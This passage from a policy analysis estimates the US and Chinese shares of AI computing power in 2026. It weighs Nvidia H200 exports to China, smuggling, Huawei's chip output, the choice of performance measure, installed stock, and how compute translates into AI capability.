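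McGuire published these figures before BIS set its limits, and they are about three times what the rule allows. Nvidia had at most 950,000 H200s in early 2026. To reach McGuire's figures, it would also have had to make at least two million more in a year when memory makers had already sold their entire output.

### Do exports replace Chinese chips?

In all of these calculations, Chinese production stays the same no matter how many American chips reach China. If Chinese companies buy fewer Ascends when they can get H200s, and Huawei makes fewer as a result, exports add less to China's computing power than IFP and McGuire suggest.

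This hardly matters within a single year, because China makes so little. If conservative B30A exports had eliminated Chinese production, the US advantage with elastic supply would have been 4.6 instead of 4.0, still far below the 31 it would have been without exports or smuggling.

The effect could be larger over several years. Conservative exports would give China 1.13 million B300e, equal to nearly seven years of Chinese production at IFP's rate for 2026, or three to four years at the rate newer estimates imply. To leave China with less computing power overall, the sales would have to prevent at least that much future production. This is possible, since Chinese output is growing and an early setback could slow it for a long time, but it is a lot to expect from one year's sales.

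The argument for sales is mostly about this longer period. Huang told an interviewer in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). On this view, every Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia becomes a Huawei customer, which gives Huawei more revenue and a better chance of competing with American companies in other countries. McGuire reports that the Trump administration approved the H200 partly because it was worried about competition from Huawei. The government also gained financially from a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

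Kyle Chan, who has no stake in Nvidia's sales, supported some of this. He told the House committee that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41%, and one of them, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. Chan also said the controls had pushed Chinese AI developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon on software. He still favoured controls on the most advanced chips, as one policy among several.

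IFP's main reply is that H200 sales don't take business from Huawei as long as factories and memory limit Huawei's output, because they meet demand that would otherwise go unmet. IFP adds that Beijing can guarantee Huawei a market anyway by telling state-backed buyers to use Chinese chips and keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. It cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and doubts that H200 sales would persuade anyone to abandon such plans.

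McGuire disputes that Huawei is a serious competitor. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

The argument about software is harder for opponents of H200 sales to dismiss. Huawei's chips are difficult to use partly because their software is unreliable. Skilled users such as DeepSeek could help fix it, but they have less reason to do so if they can buy H200s. IFP acknowledges this but thinks it is too late to prevent such help, because the Chinese government has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even though this led to a failed training run. IFP also argues that better software would help little without more chips, but that argument is weaker than it was in December 2025, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double in 2026.

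### How Beijing responded in 2026

IFP and McGuire both expected Beijing to allow imports of Nvidia chips. McGuire thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and IFP expected restrictions on Nvidia imports to be brief or limited if Beijing cared about falling further behind. Washington then offered the H200, but Beijing kept most of them out.

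The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Beijing was considering importing 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to temporarily relieve a shortage of chips for training without giving up on self-sufficiency. A few days later US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

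The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten approved companies had the same allowance, the total would equal IFP's estimate of the legal cap, one million chips.

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

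Nvidia's own figures are much smaller. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, just before it stopped shipping them. That is 2.2% of that quarter's data-centre revenue. At $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 89,000 H200s. If Nvidia's customers paid for complete eight-chip servers at $400,000 to $500,000 each, the money would cover 38,000 to 48,000 chips, which fits Grunewald's estimate that about 40,000 had entered the mainland.

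The 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price per chip, so they can't all be part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may not have recorded the revenue yet, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

Demand for the chips was strong throughout. In October a Chinese university's purchase record listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). By the end of that month, the quoted price for an eight-chip server was about triple its level a year earlier. These are only two prices, and the second is not from a completed sale. A Reuters review, republished as *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), found Chinese projects and contracts worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes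 buildings, power systems and projects still being planned, so it can't be used as a count of chips.

For 2026, these events support IFP's view of displacement. Huawei sold everything it made while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in a warehouse, so releasing those chips would probably have added to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The 600,000 H200s equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

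Beijing might have kept Nvidia's chips out to protect Huawei's future sales, which would mean that Chinese officials share Nvidia's view that imports slow the domestic industry. It might also have wanted to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. In either case, American permission to sell was not enough for Nvidia to hold the Chinese market, because Beijing could also restrict its sales and left it with very little of that market.

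### The ratio with late-2026 estimates

None of the large export scenarios came true. Events in 2026 were closest to IFP's case of smuggling with inelastic supply, plus a small number of licensed sales and an unknown amount of renting. The same formula therefore still works with newer inputs, which the table gives in millions of H100e, measured by FP8 speed where a chip supports it.

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
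|---|---|---|---|
| Output of US designers | 34 | 28–40 | Nvidia's likely sales of 21–25 million, plus 7–15 million from the others |
| Made in China | 1.1 | 0.7–1.5 | Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, plus 25% for other designers |
| Licensed purchases | 0.06 | 0.04–0.09 | Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales |
| Smuggled | 0.6 | 0.2–1.2 | Trade data, and what remains of the 1.5 gigawatts after subtracting Epoch AI's total through 2025 |
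| Rented | 0.3 | 0.1–0.9 | 2% to 15% of Nvidia's sales to partner countries |

Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast puts Google, Amazon, AMD and Microsoft at a combined 6.8 million chips. If each chip were only as powerful as an H100, they would add about 7 million H100e. If Nvidia had 63% of the total, as IFP assumed, the other companies would add 12 to 15 million H100e. The central value of 34 million is the middle of the resulting range.

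The low figure for Chinese production assumes that Huawei sells about a million chips, a number inferred from its revenue, instead of Epoch's 1.5 million. The high figure adds 70% to Epoch's forecast to cover the other designers. The central value for smuggling is near the top of what the trade data supports, because that data misses some routes. The value for renting is an assumption.

Licensed and smuggled chips come out of American output before the 75/25 split. Rented chips come out of the partner countries' quarter, so they increase China's total without reducing the American one. Adding the routes one at a time gives:

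| Routes included | Calculation with central values | US advantage | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China only | 25.5 ÷ 1.1 | 23 | 14–43 |
| Plus licensed purchases | 25.5 ÷ 1.16 | 22 | 13–41 |
| Plus smuggling | 25.0 ÷ 1.76 | 14 | 7–32 |
| Plus renting | 25.0 ÷ 2.06 | 12 | 5–29 |

The results would reach the ends of each range only if every input were wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If one input moves to either end of its range and the others stay at their central values, the final ratio stays between about 9 and 15. Smuggling, renting, Chinese production and American output affect the ratio to a similar degree, while licensed purchases were too small to matter.

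The first row is close to IFP's result of 21 for 2026 on the same measure. IFP used about 17 million H100e for American designers and 0.6 million for Chinese ones. Both estimates have since roughly doubled, so the ratio barely changed. With smuggling included, the ratio is 9.4 using IFP's inputs and 14 now. The US lead looks larger because the estimate of American output doubled while the estimate of smuggling stayed about the same.

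Larger licensed sales would have changed the result much more than any of these revisions. If China had imported one million H200s, the central ratio with all four routes would be about 8 instead of 12. With McGuire's three million, it would be between 4 and 5. If Beijing let all 600,000 chips stocked in Hong Kong into the mainland before the end of the year, the ratio would fall from 12 to about 9.

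## How the choice of measure changes the ratio

The US advantage of about 12 times compares chips by their FP8 speed. Other measures give very different ratios for the same chips.

### The same chips on five measures

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. The table compares their output on five measures. The last column counts only the 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The totals for memory, bandwidth and TPP come from multiplying each chip's specifications by the number of those chips Epoch forecasts, with Rubins making up 22% of Nvidia's chips.

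| Measure | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's lead | Lead if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 4 | 25 |
| Memory capacity | 1.7 billion GB | 180 million GB | 9 | 73 |
| Memory bandwidth | 65 million TB/s | 3.9 million TB/s | 17 | 71 |
| FP8 speed | 23 million H100e | 880,000 H100e | 26 | nearly 200 |
| TPP | 29 million H100e | 890,000 H100e | 33 | about 240 |

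Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast in FP8, which together give the 26-fold lead in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total is at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

The gap in processing is 200-fold because Nvidia gets 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much processing per gigabyte. Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so the bandwidth gap is only 71-fold. Epoch expects these gaps to narrow to about 100-fold in processing and 32-fold in bandwidth by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows.

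But the 200-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to what China can make on its own, because it leaves out the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, whose slower memory is probably also Chinese. Including them raises Huawei's total to 500,000 H100e and cuts Nvidia's lead to 46 to 1.

### Processing power for training, bandwidth for running models

For each token (a word or part of a word), a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight. If each weight is one byte, the chip does two operations for every byte it reads. A B300 reads 8 trillion bytes per second, so it would do 16 trillion operations per second if it processed one token at a time, less than 0.4% of its FP8 speed. It would have to process about 280 tokens together to use its full speed.

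This is easy in training because the developer has all the text in advance and can process it in large batches, so processing power is usually the limit. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip can only group tokens from different users. IFP explains that these groups stay small because requests arrive unpredictably and users want quick replies. The chip also has to read a stored record of each conversation. As a result, its arithmetic units are often idle while data is read from memory.

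The 26-fold gap is therefore the better guide to training. Bandwidth seems the better guide to generating answers, but the 17-fold gap understates Huawei's disadvantage there, because nearly a third of its bandwidth is in the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing prompts. Without those chips, the bandwidth gap is 25-fold, so Huawei is hardly any closer to Nvidia in the chips best suited to generating answers.

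Huawei does better on bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI compares a $40,000 B300 with an Ascend 950DT, which has half the bandwidth, and finds them equal on this measure if the 950DT costs $20,000. RTHK reported a price of about $10,000 for a version with HBM, and at that price Huawei would offer twice as much bandwidth per dollar. This could make Ascends attractive for running models, but it doesn't give China more of them, since Huawei already sells all it can make.

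### How much FP4 is worth

FP4 speed explains both Nvidia's larger lead by TPP and IFP's range of 21 to 49 for the US advantage without exports or smuggling.

At the low end, IFP counts every chip at its FP8 speed. At the high end, it triples the value of chips that can use 4-bit numbers, because a B300 in a 72-chip rack is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. IFP applies this to all of Nvidia's output, 63% of the American total, and to another 7% for Google. That is about half of Google's share, because its TPUs support a 4-bit format that helps with running models but not with training them. The remaining 30% gets no bonus:

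0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4

Multiplying the low figure of 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, close to IFP's 49. IFP's earlier figure of 31 used TPP, which counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation. Under TPP, a B300's FP4 performance is therefore 1.5 times its FP8 performance, instead of the three times it would be if every operation counted equally.

The top of the range applies only if developers do all their calculations on Nvidia chips in FP4, and in December 2025 they were far from doing so. OpenAI had trained its GPT-OSS model partly with 4-bit numbers, but it mixed them with longer ones, so the chips still had to calculate at FP8 speed. Nvidia had trained a model in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality, but it was a small model, with only 12 billion parameters. Google and Anthropic relied on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which don't support 4-bit training.

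It is unclear how far developers have got since then. IFP cites an Epoch AI analysis that found earlier number formats took three to four years to spread. The B200 arrived in late 2024, so full adoption by the end of 2026 would be unusually fast. The true advantage on IFP's inputs is probably closer to 21 than 49.

IFP also assumed that Huawei's chips couldn't calculate in FP4. This was true of the 910C, but the 950 does 2,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, twice its FP8 speed. If both companies' customers fully used FP4, and an FP4 operation counted as much as an FP8 one, Epoch's forecasts would come to 58 million H100e for Nvidia and 1.4 million for Huawei, a ratio of about 40 to 1. Counting FP4 only for Nvidia would raise the ratio to 66 to 1.

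### IFP's and Epoch's forecasts in the same unit

Converting IFP's and Epoch's forecasts for Nvidia to a common unit doesn't bring them together:

| Unit | IFP, October 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Epoch ÷ IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e by TPP | 16.4 million | 29 million | 1.8 |
| H100e by FP8 speed | 11 million | 23 million | 2.1 |

IFP's FP8 figure assumes that all its B300-equivalents are actual B300s. On that assumption, IFP expected 4.34 million chips and Epoch expects 36% more. Epoch's average chip is also 54% faster, because its forecast includes Rubins. Together these differences account for the whole gap (1.36 × 1.54 = 2.1). The two groups disagree about Nvidia's output, and Nvidia's 2026 revenue fits Epoch's forecast better.

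### Peak speed and achieved speed

None of these ratios accounts for how much of its peak speed a chip reaches in practice. McGuire reports DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest about 80%. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips fell short by the same proportion, they would provide 650,000 H100e instead of 880,000, and Nvidia's lead would rise from 26 times to 35 times. This correction is rough because McGuire doesn't say what kind of work DeepSeek tested, and the newer 950 may do better or worse.

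Software can matter more than the chip. Epoch AI cites a test by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

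Other Chinese companies may have had more success. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. Epoch thinks Huawei's software could improve quickly now that scarcity gives Chinese developers a reason to work on it.

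Huawei is most competitive in networking. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 910Cs at 400 gigabytes per second each. One CloudMatrix has about 310 H100e of processing power, compared with 180 for a rack of B300s, so Huawei is ahead if you compare single systems. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 chips. But at that size Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, and it hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the system.

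Building larger systems also doesn't increase the number of chips. McGuire calculates that even in his aggressive forecast, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 rack-sized systems.

Performance claims can exaggerate the American lead too. Nvidia advertises its GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at running models. IFP found that a factor of 2 came from testing the GB200 at FP4 and the H200 at FP8, 3.5 from choosing a task that suited the GB200's network, and 2.5 from ignoring the H200's lower price. Removing all three leaves the GB200 1.7 times as fast per dollar. The networking correction assumes that H200s can work in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Without that assumption, industry experts told IFP, the GB200's advantage for a typical large model would be 2.5 to 5 times. The H200s stored in Hong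 Kong would therefore be much more useful to Chinese companies than Nvidia's marketing implies.

Finally, some chips are idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from demand, and assumes only 10% to 30% of the country's installed chips are operating at any moment. Its central assumption is 20%, and changing that by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100e.

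### Nvidia and Huawei, or the United States and China

The ratio between Nvidia and Huawei differs from the ratio between the US and China, although people often use the first to stand for the second. The table uses Epoch's forecasts for the two companies and the central estimates from the scenario calculations for the rest.

| Comparison for 2026 | Millions of H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output to Huawei's | 23 ÷ 0.88 | 26 |
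| All US-designed chips to all Chinese-made chips | 34 ÷ 1.1 | 31 |
| Computing power acquired by the US to that acquired by China | 25.0 ÷ 2.06 | 12 |

McGuire expected the American lead to grow once other companies were included, because Huawei probably makes up more of Chinese output than Nvidia does of American output. He estimated that Google's 2025 chips had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's, while 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would have 12% as much as Huawei's under his aggressive forecast. The estimates for 2026 also show a larger lead when other companies are included, but only slightly larger. If the other Chinese designers add 70% to Huawei's output instead of 25%, the ratio of US-designed to Chinese-made chips falls from 31 to 23.

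The ratio for acquired computing power is much lower because some American chips go to partner countries and some reach China. On the central estimates, American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent provide 47% of the computing power China gains in 2026. Huawei's output, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, is therefore a poor measure of how much China obtains.

### Installed stock

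AI developers can also use chips from earlier years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

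By these shares, the five American companies have 14 times as much computing power as China, but the shares leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, or about 3% of the world's stock. Counting those chips as China's raises its share to about 8% and lowers the ratio to 9. At the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million H100e, smuggled chips would make up most of China's stock and the ratio would be between 5 and 6.

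*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall US advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, gives a similar figure of roughly seven to one.

The stock grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. On the central estimates for 2026, American buyers gain 25 million H100e, more than the whole world owned when the year began. China gains about 1.8 million, not counting rented chips. Adding the American buyers' 25 million to the five companies' 14 million would give about 39 million H100e by the end of the year, compared with 3.5 million in China, raising the ratio from 9 to about 11.

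A country's total also doesn't show how much computing power it has in one place, which matters for training large models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chip models were probably inside.

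Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 105,000 Huawei 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e), with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100e in late December and 141,000 in early 2028. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's current capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

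Data centres are often compared by electrical power, which makes China look stronger. Horinger's computing equipment uses an estimated 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An eight-chip B300 server needs at most about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e on IFP's figures, although that excludes some networking equipment. A Chinese site full of Ascends may therefore have only about 40% as much computing capacity as an American site of the same wattage.

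### From computing power to AI capability

McGuire says the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a sevenfold lead in computing power would be worth about 16 months. Wang estimates that the leading American developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors, a smaller lead than the difference in computing power alone would suggest.

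One reason may be that better algorithms have mattered more than bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress.

China already has enough computing power for a very large training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the government. Horinger's chips have a combined peak speed of about 8 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit formats. At 30% of that speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 48 days. DeepSeek's failed run shows that Huawei's software might prevent this, even though there are enough chips.

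Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them. Parrack argues that this advantage will grow as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips will then also run extra AI researchers. More chips also let a country run more AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its military.

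The effect also depends on how a country divides its chips among developers. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. China's entire stock at the end of 2025, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, was about 1.7 million H100e. A single developer with all of it would have had about a third as much computing power as Google but two and a half times as much as xAI, a leading American developer.
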